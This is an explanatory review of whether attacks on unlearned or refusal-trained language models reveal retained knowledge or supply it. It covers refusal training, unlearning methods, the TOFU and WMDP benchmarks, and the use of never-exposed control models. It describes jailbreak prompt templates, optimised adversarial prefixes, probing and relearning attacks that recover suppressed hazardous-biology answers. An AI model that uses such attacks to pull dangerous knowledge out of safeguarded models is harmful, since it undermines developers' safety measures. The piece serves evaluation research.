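# Whether safety attacks on language models change stored knowledge or only surface behaviour

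## How language models store facts, and what unlearning and attacks do

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, from which it learns facts such as which company owns another, where a singer was born and how a virus spreads. Some of these facts are private, some come from copyrighted books, and a few would help somebody build a weapon. Developers therefore train the model further, either to make it decline certain requests or to remove the material altogether. Evaluators then attack the retrained model with trick prompts, altered questions, inspection of its internals or more training, to see whether they can still extract the information.

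An attack on a language model often gets it to give an answer that its developers trained it not to give. The model may have stored the fact all along, and the developers' training may have changed only its surface behaviour, meaning what it outputs for a given input. Or the attack may have supplied the fact. The output looks the same in both cases, but a developer who has promised that a model no longer contains a dangerous procedure needs to know which one happened.

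### From question to answer

A model's weights are numbers learned in training, and they stay the same from one question to the next. Its activations are the intermediate results it computes from those weights for one input. The model finally computes output probabilities, one for each token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. Stored knowledge means information in the weights about a fact, whether or not the model will ever state that fact.

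In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how two early models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the correct continuation is "Apple". They used about 1,200 sentences per model, all of which the model completed correctly, and switched off parts of the computation to see what stopped working.

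The model first splits the sentence into tokens and looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 in GPT-2 and 28 in GPT-J. Each layer adds two updates to every vector. One comes from attention, which carries information between positions in the sentence, and the other comes from a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately.

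In the early layers, the feed-forward networks add many kinds of information related to the company to the vector at the end of "Beats Music". When Geva and colleagues cancelled those early updates in GPT-2, the share of related terms in such vectors fell by about 88%. Cancelling attention instead reduced it by less than 30%. Next, the relation ("is owned by") reaches the last position in the sentence. Attention in the upper layers then uses the relation to select "Apple" from the information in the Beats Music vector and copies it to the last position. This selection is substantial, since before it happened the right answer ranked on average about thousandth among the tokens that the subject's vector suggested.

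The vector at the last position finally yields a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{w} e^{z_w}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the score of token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The probabilities must add up to one, so training that lowers the probability of "Apple" raises the total probability of the other tokens. The formula does not require any change to what the early layers compute about Beats Music, so a model can stop outputting "Apple" while most of the computation that led to it is still in place.

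It is harder to say exactly where the fact is stored. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) describes the feed-forward networks as a lookup table, in which one set of weights detects a pattern in the text and a second set adds the matching content. Geva and colleagues found some of the pairings between subjects and answers in the attention weights as well. They also cite Hase and colleagues, who found that an editor can change a fact by altering weights outside the places where tracing methods locate it, so removing a fact cleanly may be difficult. GPT-2 and GPT-J are small and old, and the test sentences covered only simple one-step facts. But *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a 2026 survey by Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, gives the same general picture for later models, in which each fact is spread across many weights, which each serve many facts, so there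 is no single entry to delete.

### Refusal training and unlearning

The most common safeguard, refusal training, leaves the model's stored facts alone. Developers fine-tune the model (train it a little further) on harmful requests paired with refusals (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026, *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*). The model learns which requests to refuse, and its decision can depend heavily on wording. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's model o3 two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. The model answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded more like a plan, though it clearly had the knowledge to answer both.

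For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to scoring each reply for safety and for helpfulness and multiplying the two scores. This makes the safeguard depend less on guessing the user's intent, but it still trains the model on its outputs. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) argues that the decision to refuse draws on only a narrow part of what a model represents about a request, and calls such training a shallow control on top of a deep model. The training method still matters, though. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of training refusal in three models and found that training on chains of reasoning produced a distinct kind of internal computation.

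Unlearning is further training intended to make a model lose chosen knowledge, whether or not it succeeds. The idea is older than chatbots. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, trace it to privacy rules and the need to remove particular people's records from systems that had already learned from them. Retraining from scratch without those records would achieve this, but it costs far too much for a modern language model, so developers look for a cheaper method.

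Unlearning methods start from two collections of text, a forget set whose content the model should lose and a retain set whose content it should keep. The original model is the model before unlearning, and the unlearned model is the model after unlearning but before any attack. Ideally, the unlearned model would behave like a never-exposed model, one that had never trained on the forget set.

Three methods come up again and again in the experiments:

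- Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards, adjusting the weights so that the answers in the forget set become less likely. It keeps pushing after an answer has gone, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, showed that the model can soon collapse into gibberish.
- Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues proposed as the cure, pushes in the same direction but eases off. Its loss for each answer is $(2/\beta)\log(1+r^{\beta})$, where $r$ is the answer's current probability divided by its probability in the original model and $\beta$ is a setting the developer chooses, so the pressure fades as $r$ approaches zero.
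- Representation misdirection (RMU), from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, works on activations instead of answers. It trains a few layers so that hazardous text produces activations close to one fixed random direction, scaled up in size, while ordinary text produces the same activations as before.

None of these objectives is defined in terms of the fact itself. Gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of particular strings of tokens, which Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, call a poor substitute for erasing the knowledge behind them. The same fact can be phrased in many ways, and the training text covers only some of them. RMU acts deeper in the model, but it may not erase the fact either. According to *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), RMU is highly sensitive to keywords, and once a hazardous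 term appears, the activations are disrupted for every later token in the prompt. That looks more like a reaction to particular words than the removal of knowledge. Li and colleagues had conceded that because RMU changes only three layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

Two years later, Shankar and colleagues call it an unresolved question whether current methods remove knowledge or merely stop the model from expressing it. They judge that no family of methods they reviewed produces the equivalent of a model retrained without the forget set.

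### Two benchmarks

Much of the evidence comes from two public tests, both from early 2024 and both still in use. They are good for different things.

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, for which GPT-4 invented 200 authors, with birthplaces, parents, prizes and book titles, and wrote 20 questions and answers about each. An experimenter fine-tunes a model on all 4,000 pairs and then tries to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors (2, 10 or 20). Since the biographies are fiction, the model cannot have learned them elsewhere. The experimenter can therefore easily build a model that was never exposed to the forgotten authors, by fine-tuning a second copy only on the retain set, the pairs about the other authors. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models. TOFU's weakness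 is that a fact learned in a few passes over a small file may be easier to remove, or to restore, than one learned from thousands of documents.

Li and colleagues' Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) tests real knowledge with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions were written by specialists and chosen to be close to dangerous information without revealing it. Each has four options, so guessing gets about 25% right, and unlearning methods are meant to lower a model's accuracy to that level. RMU, for example, lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%. The usual scoring method counts whichever of the letters A, B, C and D gets the model's highest score as its answer, so a refusal in words doesn't affect the result.

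Unlearning does not use the benchmark's questions. For biology, the forget set consists of research papers related to the questions, and the retain set is general text from Wikipedia. A low score is therefore evidence about a subject area and not just about a list of memorised items. Li and colleagues take it as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but a model whose activations turn to noise at the word "virus" would also score near 25%. There is also no ready-made comparison model, because the facts appear throughout ordinary training data. Researchers still use the benchmark, often with Zephyr-7B, as *UnlearningSoup* (2026) does.

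### Four ways to attack

In *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) tried four kinds of attack on unlearned models. Most tests in the field use one of these four kinds.

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to elicit answers that developers trained a model to withhold, for instance by wrapping the request in a story. An input perturbation changes a question's wording, spelling, language or format but keeps its meaning. A cruder method, which Wang and colleagues call token noising, replaces 5% of the tokens in a text with random ones. A probe is a small separate model that a tester trains to predict a fact or label from the language model's activations, without relying on its written output. Relearning means training the unlearned model further, often on a handful of examples, to see whether the lost knowledge returns. Some testers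 also edit or delete weights directly.

### Two questions that one result can blur

When an attack succeeds, whether it changed the model's knowledge is a separate question from what its success shows about the earlier attempt to remove that knowledge.

How an attack works largely determines whether it changes a model's stored knowledge. Jailbreaks and reworded questions leave the model's weights unchanged. Probing does too, because it trains only a separate small model. Relearning, which trains the model further, does change the weights and can add facts that were not there before.

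An attack can supply the answer even when it leaves the weights unchanged. Suppose an unlearned model no longer gives the genre of Carmen Montenegro, one of TOFU's invented authors, who writes historical fiction. A tester tries a role-playing prompt, and the model replies "historical fiction". If the prompt contained no hint and the reply is more than a lucky guess at a common genre, then the fact was still in the weights and the unlearning had only suppressed it. But if the prompt described an author of novels about medieval Spain, the reply is weak evidence that the model still stores her genre. Probes carry a similar risk, because a probe is itself a small model and may learn the answers from its own training examples instead of finding them in the activations.

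Now suppose the tester retrains the model on Montenegro's biography and then gets the right genre. The retraining changed the weights using text that contained the answer, so the result doesn't show what the unlearning left behind. Retraining on other authors' biographies is more informative. If the model then gives Montenegro's genre, and a model that never saw the fact does not give it after the same training, the unlearned weights most likely still held some information about it, and the attack both changed the model and revealed that the removal had failed.

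A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one. The fact may be gone, or the tester may have used the wrong prompt, probed the wrong layer or retrained the model too little.

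## Stating what would count as a change in stored knowledge

The claim that a model "still knows" something is too vague to test unless the tester specifies which fact is at stake, where in the model the information might be, and what a model without it would look like. Researchers have two main standards for a model without the information. Under the first, the weights no longer carry information about a particular answer. Under the second, the model matches one that never trained on the data. The same model can meet one standard and fail the other.

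### Information in the weights

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by comparing the real world with an imagined one in which the fact is different. Their example is the founding year of the World Health Organization (WHO), which is 1948. In the imagined world, the organisation began in 1949 and every document gives that year. Developers train a model in each world and run the same unlearning procedure on both. If the procedure removes the fact, nobody who examines the resulting weights can tell which world they came from. The weights may still differ, because training involves random choices, but the difference must not depend on the year.

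In symbols, let $Y$ be the answer, $\theta$ the weights after the original training and $U$ the unlearning procedure. The procedure removes the fact if and only if

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. With two equally likely years the uncertainty starts at 1 bit, so

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 1 - H(Y \mid U(\theta))$$

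where $H(Y \mid U(\theta))$ is the uncertainty left for somebody who has studied the weights. If the weights give the year away, nothing is left and the mutual information is 1 bit. If the observer can still do no better than toss a coin, it is zero. An observer who names the right year nine times in ten has at most 0.47 bits of uncertainty left, so the weights must carry at least 0.53 bits.

Under this definition, a model can answer a question wrong every time and still retain the information. Suppose the developers unlearn the date by training the model to say "1949", and in the other world the same procedure would train it to say "1948". Anyone who knows the procedure can find the right year by picking the one the model doesn't give, so the weights still carry the full bit. Deeb and Roger test a similar method, which trains the model on every wrong option of a multiple-choice question.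 The right option may then stand out as the only one the model wasn't trained to give. Accuracy reliably below chance is therefore a sign that information remains.

Deeb and Roger spell out the limits of the definition, which applies only to facts that are practically impossible to guess. A model that knows what the WHO is can rule out a founding date a million years ago without having read the real one. Clues elsewhere in the training data can also reveal a fact. If the developers remove every sentence that states the founding year but keep an article about the organisation's fiftieth anniversary in 1998, the model can work out the answer. The definition best suits isolated facts such as dates, and it doesn't suit a broad skill such as coding because nobody can break that skill into facts that give no clues to one another.

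A tester also cannot apply the definition literally, because mutual information describes what a procedure would do across many worlds, and the tester has one set of weights from one world. Testers can instead check many facts at once. A model that guesses has a one-in-two chance of getting a two-option question right, but only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting ten out of ten. Deeb and Roger retrain the unlearned model on some facts and score it on others. Because the two sets are unrelated, high accuracy shows that the weights held information. Low accuracy is much weaker evidence that they did not. Deeb and Roger point out that a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that exposing some facts would not expose the others.

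The definition may also be stricter than safety requires, since it counts information that nobody has the means to extract. Deeb and Roger accept that making dangerous knowledge hard enough to reach could be sufficient. They ask developers to say whether they claim to have removed the knowledge or made it hard to reach.

### Weights, activations and outputs

Most tests measure information somewhere other than in the weights. When the model answers a fixed prompt that contains no clue, information about the answer can only flow from the weights to the activations and from there to the output. No step can add any, so

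$$I(Y;\text{output}) \le I(Y;\text{activations}) \le I(Y;\text{weights})$$

This is the data-processing inequality, and it is why a successful attack is stronger evidence than a failed one. The weights must contain the year if the output reliably reveals it, but when the output reveals nothing, the information may have been lost at any stage.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) proves that information about an answer can be present in a model's activations and lost at the last layer. Adding the same amount to every token's score before softmax doesn't change the probabilities. So if moving the activations in some direction raises all the scores equally, the activations can encode the answer along that direction without affecting the output. The proof, which assumes normally distributed noise, caps the information in the output at $\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu)$,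 where $\varepsilon$ measures how far the direction is from raising all scores equally and $\mu$ is the average position along it for each answer. When $\varepsilon$ is zero, the output reveals nothing about the answer, but the information in the activations depends only on the earlier layers and can be arbitrarily large. A real model may not contain a direction for which $\varepsilon$ is exactly zero. The proof only shows that this gap is possible, and experiments are needed to determine whether a given method produces it.

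*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) compares a model's activations before and after unlearning. It divides the information in the original activations into "residual knowledge", which is also present in the unlearned model's activations, and "unlearned knowledge", which is not. If the original activations carried 0.9 bits and 0.6 of those were also present after unlearning, the residual knowledge would be 0.6 bits and the unlearned knowledge 0.3 bits.

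To estimate these quantities, they train simple classifiers and cite Fano's inequality to link a classifier's errors to mutual information. The version they print is uninformative for a two-way label, because its minimum error rate is never above zero. A sharper version supports their reasoning. If the two labels are equally common and the classifier has error rate $e$, the activations carry at least $1 - H_b(e)$ bits about the label, where $H_b(e)$ is the uncertainty of a guess that is wrong with probability $e$.

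A bigger difficulty is that the classifiers predict whether a text belonged to the forget set, not the answer to a question about it. Activations might mark a passage as one that the developers targeted without containing any information about the author's birthplace, so a claim about the birthplace needs a measurement of that fact. RMU deliberately gives hazardous text unusual activations, so it could even make forget-set membership easier to predict.

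### Matching a model that never saw the data

The older standard compares the whole unlearned model with one retrained from scratch without the forget set. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) calls unlearning exact when it produces the same probability distribution over weights as retraining. The standard has to compare distributions because training runs with different random seeds end in different weights.

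Exact matches are rarely attainable for large models, so researchers use an approximate version borrowed from differential privacy, a mathematical framework for limiting what a system reveals about any one record. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, set it out as follows. For every set $R$ of possible weights,

$$\Pr[\text{unlearned} \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{retrained} \in R] + \delta$$

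and the same must hold with the two models swapped. Here $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are tolerances that the developer chooses. If both are zero, the distributions are identical. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is zero, no outcome is more than about 11% likelier under one procedure than under the other.

This standard is stricter than Deeb and Roger's because it covers everything about the model. A method that erased the WHO's founding year but ruined the model's French would meet their definition and fail this one. But this standard can also be more lenient. If the forget set is a single web page that gives the year, a retrained model would still learn the year from thousands of other pages, so an unlearned model that answers "1948" behaves as it should. Yoon and colleagues agree that a correctly unlearned model should be able to answer from the data it was allowed to keep. Exact retraining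 guarantees removal in Deeb and Roger's sense only when the remaining data contains no clue to the answer. TOFU comes close to that condition by using invented authors, which is a large part of the benchmark's appeal.

Triantafillou and colleagues explain the difference with a memorisation score that Feldman proposed in 2020. The score is the probability that a model gets an example right after training on the full dataset, minus the probability after training on the same data without that example. For one of many web pages about the WHO, the score would be close to zero, and deleting the page should hardly change the model. For the only sentence about an invented author's birthplace, it could be close to one. So before treating a correct answer as failed unlearning, a tester needs to know whether a model that never saw the example would also have got it right.

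Outsiders can't easily check whether a model meets this standard. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) showed that two datasets with no examples in common can lead to practically identical weights, because different batches of examples can change the weights in almost the same way. No one can therefore prove from the weights alone which data produced them. The paper concludes that a model's owner must supply auditable evidence of the procedure used. An outside tester can still refute a claim of deletion by showing that the unlearned model behaves differently from a retrained one, but such tests can't certify that the data was deleted.

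Yoon and colleagues argue that retraining is the right standard even if it is too expensive for some developers, and that those who can't meet it should name a substitute. They suggest a smaller retraining study, or a checkpoint saved before the forget set entered training. The checkpoint is an imperfect substitute because it also lacks all the other training that came afterwards.

### Deleting data and removing a concept

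Two 2026 papers argue that researchers use "unlearning" for two different goals, but the papers assign the word to opposite goals. Triantafillou and colleagues use "untraining" for undoing the influence of particular examples and "unlearning" for removing the whole concept they represent. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "machine unlearning" for deleting specified data, and would call most other efforts suppression, editing or refusal. "Data deletion" and "concept removal" are plainer names for the two goals.

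Data deletion and concept removal differ formally in which model the result should match. Data deletion should match a model retrained without the forget set, while concept removal should match one retrained without any example of the concept, of which the forget set is only a sample. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset of shapes that contains many circles and few stars. The forget set holds one star and two circles. After data deletion, the model gets the star wrong but still recognises the two circles, because it learned about circles from all the others. After concept removal, it fails on all circles and stars.

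The choice of test should depend on whether the goal is data deletion, as when a person withdraws consent for the use of their records, or concept removal, as when a developer promises that a model no longer contains a dangerous procedure. Membership inference, which tries to detect whether a given text was in the training data, is a reasonable check on deletion. Triantafillou and colleagues warn against using it for dangerous knowledge, since it may find no trace of the papers in the forget set while the model still contains the procedure from other papers.

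Concept removal is harder to define. Triantafillou and colleagues call their definition a sketch and acknowledge that listing every example of a concept may be impossible in practice. They add that the forget set may not have been in a large pretrained model's training data. In that case, there is no reference model to train. Deeb and Roger's definition is easier to use here because it needs only a list of questions whose answers nobody could guess.

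A list of facts from a dataset would miss any general improvement in reasoning that the dataset produced, though. Yoon and colleagues describe a model trained, without permission, on another model's worked solutions to mathematics problems. The developer later makes it refuse every question in that dataset. Even if the solutions themselves were gone, the model could still reason better because it had trained on them. A comparison with a retrained model could reveal this improvement.

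*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes removal, which acts on the influence of data on a model's weights, from suppression, which acts on the model's outputs. It warns that treating the two as interchangeable causes confusion about what a method can do for legal compliance. This distinction is independent of the one between data and concepts, so a developer may target an entire concept and still only suppress it.

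### A causal graph of attacks

To find a metric that tracks stored knowledge, Wang and colleagues draw a causal graph with five elements: the knowledge in the weights, the model's superficial behaviour, its output, the metric, and the attack. Knowledge affects both the metric and the output. The attack affects superficial behaviour, which in turn affects the output, but no arrow runs from the attack to knowledge. An attack can therefore change the output a great deal without changing the knowledge that a good metric should measure, so Wang and colleagues look for metrics whose scores before and after an attack are linearly related.

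One of their weaker premises is that every metric they consider responds to knowledge "more or less", which needs its own test. A score that was always 0.5 would stay the same under any attack but measure nothing. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, therefore first check whether a score can distinguish 30 models trained on the facts from 30 that were not.

A model's failure to express knowledge does not show that it lacks that knowledge, even though it is hard to dispute that knowledge affects output. In their proof, Reisizadeh and colleagues describe a model that has the knowledge but produces the same output as it would without it.

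The claim that attacks work through superficial behaviour is less informative than it looks, because Wang and colleagues define superficial behaviour as whatever carries the effect of an attack without changing the underlying knowledge. That definition gives a tester no independent way to recognise it. The idea fits refusals well, since a jailbreak can override a model's tendency to refuse, but it does not fit a prompt that contains a hint. In that case the output improves because the attacker supplied information, and the graph has no arrow for this effect.

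The missing arrow from attack to knowledge matters most, because leaving it out assumes that attacks don't change stored knowledge, which is the question at issue. The assumption is safe for a prompt but false for retraining on the forgotten answers. Wang and colleagues know this, and use the assumption as a reason to prefer some attacks over others. But taking a stable score as proof that an attack left knowledge unchanged would be circular, because the graph already assumes it.

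Dorna and colleagues replace the assumption with a comparison. They call an intervention benign if it does not reintroduce the forgotten facts. Their examples are retraining on other data and quantisation, which rounds the weights to lower precision. A verdict of "forgotten" should survive such an intervention. When they retrain on the forget set itself, they expect even a never-exposed model to improve, so they compute

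$$r = \frac{\text{gain of the never-exposed model}}{\text{gain of the unlearned model}}$$

and cap it at 1. If the never-exposed model's score rises by 0.2 and the unlearned model's by 0.4, $r$ is 0.5, which suggests that the unlearned model had a head start. Dorna and colleagues use the ratio to grade metrics, but the comparison behind it is just as useful for judging a model. It still relies on the tester to make sure that supposedly benign data contains no clues.

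### Which attacks suit the purpose

Wang and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks and probing are better tests of unlearning than relearning and token noise, on the grounds that a proper attack changes behaviour without changing stored knowledge. That criterion is slightly too strict, because an attack only has to avoid adding knowledge. Quantisation, which rounds the weights, may destroy some of the information in them but can't add any, because the rounded weights depend only on the originals. If an unlearned model recovers its lost facts after quantisation, its weights must have contained them before quantisation.

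What matters is whether the attack brings in information about the answer. Let $E$ stand for everything the attacker adds, such as prompts, training examples and labels, and let $\theta_u$ be the unlearned weights. Then

$$I(Y;\text{result}) \le I(Y;E) + I(Y;\theta_u \mid E)$$

The term $I(Y;E)$ is the information about $Y$ in the attacker's material $E$ alone, and $I(Y;\theta_u \mid E)$ is the information that the weights $\theta_u$ add. A successful attack is evidence of stored knowledge only if the attacker's material alone is not enough to account for the success.

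By that measure the jailbreaks do well, because neither of the two templates Wang and colleagues use contains the fact. One tells the model not to apologise and to answer the question, and the other tells it to begin by announcing that it knows the answer. The scoring does less well, because extraction strength, exact memorisation (the share of tokens predicted correctly) and perplexity (how unlikely the model rates a text) all involve giving the model earlier parts of the correct answer while testing it on later parts. ROUGE-L avoids this by comparing a freely written answer with the reference.

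Their version of probing should rank lower. They train a linear decoder on the activations for five passes over the whole TOFU dataset, including the authors that the model was supposed to forget, so the decoder's training data contains the answers. Reisizadeh and colleagues avoid this by training their decoders on one part of the forget set and testing them on another. Dorna and colleagues train a decoder only on the retain set and get very low scores. The facts may be missing from the layer they examined, or a decoder trained this way may be unable to read them.

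Wang and colleagues have good reason to distrust their relearning attack, because it trains the model for one pass on the data it should have lost. The problem is the choice of data, so retraining on unrelated facts, as Deeb and Roger do, can be as informative as a jailbreak. Retraining on the lost facts instead shows how easily someone could make the model useful for the forbidden task again.

Token noise instead tests how well a score copes with a faulty answer key. Wang and colleagues use the text with random tokens in it as the reference answer, which changes neither the weights nor any answer that the model writes freely. If the noise happens to corrupt "1948" in the key, a model that gives the right year loses marks. Some scores are computed by feeding the model the reference text. The random tokens then enter its context and can disturb its predictions, but this mostly measures tolerance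 of garbled text. Token noise meets half of Wang and colleagues' own criterion because it leaves knowledge unchanged, but it fails the other half because it doesn't change behaviour.

The table sorts the attacks by what they alter. It also includes steering, in which a tester adds a vector to the activations while the model runs.

| Attack | Changes the weights? | Changes the input? | Changes the activations? | Changes the scoring? | Can bring in outside information about the answer? |
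|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompt | No | Yes | Yes, through the input | No | Yes, if the prompt contains a hint |
| Rewording or translation | No | Yes | Yes, through the input | Only if the expected answer changes too | Yes, if the new wording contains a clue |
| Token noise, as run by Wang and colleagues | No | Only for scores that show the model the reference text | Only for those same scores | Yes | The noise can't, but the rest of the reference text can if the model sees it |
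| Probe | No | No | No, it only reads them | Yes, its prediction replaces the written answer | Yes, if its training data contains the tested answers or clues to them |
| Steering | No | No | Yes, directly | No | Yes, if the tester derives the vector from the answers |
| Relearning on the lost facts | Yes | No | Yes, through the weights | No | Yes, it supplies the answers |
| Relearning on unrelated facts | Yes | No | Yes, through the weights | No | Only if the facts turn out to be related |
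| Quantisation | Yes | No | Yes, through the weights | No | No |

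## Checking that the attack did not supply the answer

A tester usually can't measure directly how much a prompt or training file reveals about the answer. A practical alternative is to run the same attack on a model that was never exposed to the fact. That model has no stored fact to uncover, so any improvement in its answers must come from the attack.

### Subtracting what the attack teaches

Suppose an attack raises an unlearned model from 30% to 55% on questions about the forget set, and raises a never-exposed model from 30% to 40%. The attack alone accounts for 10 of the 25 points, and the other 15 suggest that the unlearned weights still held information. Dorna and colleagues compare the same two gains as a ratio. Subtracting one from the other gives

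$$\text{excess gain} = (u_{\text{after}} - u_{\text{before}}) - (n_{\text{after}} - n_{\text{before}})$$

where $u$ is the accuracy of the unlearned model and $n$ that of the never-exposed model. Both models should have the same architecture and get the same amount of training or searching. If the attack involves a search for a prompt, the tester should repeat the search on the never-exposed model, because a prompt tuned to one model may do nothing to another.

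The correction can be large. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) tested image classifiers that had been retrained without one class of picture and scored 0% on it. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, one relearning attack typically raised accuracy on that class to about 66%, and another raised it to about 12%. The classifiers had never been trained on the class, so the attacks themselves had taught it.

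*UNO* (2025) applied the control to image generators. It gave each unlearned model and a retrained one the same 50 training updates on 20 examples, then compared how often each produced the forgotten kind of image. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, every unlearned model recovered more than the retrained one, which is good evidence that the unlearned models had kept some of the information. Results differed on other datasets. Each figure comes from a single run with 128 generated images, so small differences are weak evidence.

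*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) ran the same relearning attacks on several unlearned language models and on one trained only on the retain set. Some versions of the attack were useless, because with one training algorithm no model recovered anything, and with another every model lost its general abilities. A tester therefore also needs a positive control, a model known to store the facts and only suppress them. If the attack can't recover the facts from that model, its failure on the unlearned model is only weak evidence that the facts are gone.

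Subtracting one model's gain from the other's can mislead when the two start at different accuracies. Suppose the unlearned model starts at 25% and the never-exposed model at 40%, and both end at 40%. The excess gain is 15 points, yet the unlearned model ends up no better than the one that never saw the facts. The attack may only have restored its ability to make a sensible guess. The tester should also report the final gap, $u_{\text{after}} - n_{\text{after}}$, which is zero here. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) addresses a similar problem when comparing two unlearning methods. It saves each model repeatedly during unlearning and attacks the versions whose accuracies nearly match.

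A model that has never seen the material can easily score 40% on a four-option test. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with hazardous biology filtered out. On WMDP's biology questions, the model trained on ordinary text scored 52.8%, and the two trained on filtered text scored 39.9% and 41.2%. Always picking the longest option scores 46%. Three other language models scored between 50% and 55% when they saw only the options, without the question.

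All three models got the same 405 questions right. On the other 868, the filtered models scored about 34% and the unfiltered one 43.2%. So a model of this size can lack most of the relevant knowledge and still score well above chance on the full test.

WMDP was released without a comparison model, but O'Brien and colleagues have released one. A tester can apply unlearning to their unfiltered model, attack it, and run the same attack on a matching model trained on filtered data. The filtered model is only approximately "never-exposed", since the keyword filter caught about 98% of the relevant documents in a test.

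### Whether a prompt can contain the answers

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that many reported failures of unlearning may be products of the attack. One of their main examples is Enhanced GCG, the prompt attack from *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. It searches for a string of about 100 tokens that helps a model answer whatever question follows it. Such a string raised the accuracy of Zephyr-7B unlearned by RMU from 29.9% to 53.9% on WMDP's biology questions.

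Feng and colleagues estimate how much information the string could hold. The model's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so 100 of them can carry

$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits}$$

They then estimate the size of the recovered answers, taking about 1,300 questions with four options each and an accuracy of 55%:

$$1{,}300 \times \log_2 4 \times 0.55 \approx 1{,}430 \text{ bits}$$

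The string has room for the answers, so they conclude that the attack may have supplied them.

The second figure is too high, because it ignores guessing. A string that held the exact answers to 40% of the questions would already produce 55% accuracy, since guessing gets a quarter of the others right. A more efficient code needs even less. The following calculation is the present author's own and assumes that the right answers are independent and evenly spread over the four options. The minimum per question is then

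$$\log_2 4 - H_b(0.45) - 0.45\log_2 3 \approx 2 - 0.993 - 0.713 \approx 0.29 \text{ bits}$$

where $H_b(0.45)$ is the uncertainty about whether an answer is wrong when 45% of answers are. For the 1,273 questions in the test that comes to about 375 bits, or 25 tokens. The correction helps Feng and colleagues' argument, because the string needs only a quarter of its capacity.

But capacity is only an upper limit. What the string contains depends on how it was made, and *An Adversarial Perspective* fitted it on only six questions, whose correct answers amount to 12 bits. The search also used the original model's activations and the text it had written in response to those questions. The original model could answer many of the other questions, so some information about their answers could have leaked into the string. But the search rewarded only success on the six questions and did not favour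 encoding the other 1,267 answers. It's much more likely that the string worked as intended, by keeping RMU from reacting to hazardous terms.

Feng and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on the WMDP biology test until it had memorised the questions, then used seven of them to optimise a prefix on that model. When they placed the prefix before the questions they gave to the ordinary version of the model, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as evidence that optimising a prompt can inject knowledge.

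The experiment shows that a prefix can raise the score of a model that had not undergone unlearning by 14 points, so a similar rise in an unlearned model is not enough to show that the unlearning had hidden anything. The result is much weaker evidence that the prefix contained the answers, because the ordinary model had been trained on plenty of biology and the prefix may have helped it use that knowledge. The prefix may also have steered the model towards stylistic cues in the options, which alone can take some larger models past 50%.

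A shuffled answer key would help separate these explanations. The experimenter would train the first model to memorise wrong answers, optimise a new prefix on it, and then try that prefix on the ordinary model. The ordinary model should start to give those wrong answers if prefixes carry answers, but not if they only help it use its own knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct control when they attacked their filtered models with similar optimised prompts. The models resisted the attack well, particularly when the prompt left out the answer options. This suggests that such prompts don't usually supply much biology knowledge, although the attack was not identical and did not use a model that had memorised the test.

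### Training on some authors and testing on others

Many testers retrain the model on facts unrelated to the ones they test. TOFU's invented authors seem ideal for this because one author's birthplace shouldn't reveal another's.

Feng and colleagues tested that assumption with 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each of TOFU's 200 authors. They used Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed and so had not been trained on any of these authors. After training on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, the model did significantly better on the questions it hadn't trained on. They conclude that training on some of the authors can improve answers about others, so a relearning attack may appear to recover facts that the model never had.

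They don't say whether they divided the questions by author. If they drew 500 questions at random, only about 6% of the authors would have had no question in the training set. Some of the improvement could then have come from learning about the same people. Some may also have come from practice with the question format, which would raise the score without teaching the model anything about the authors.

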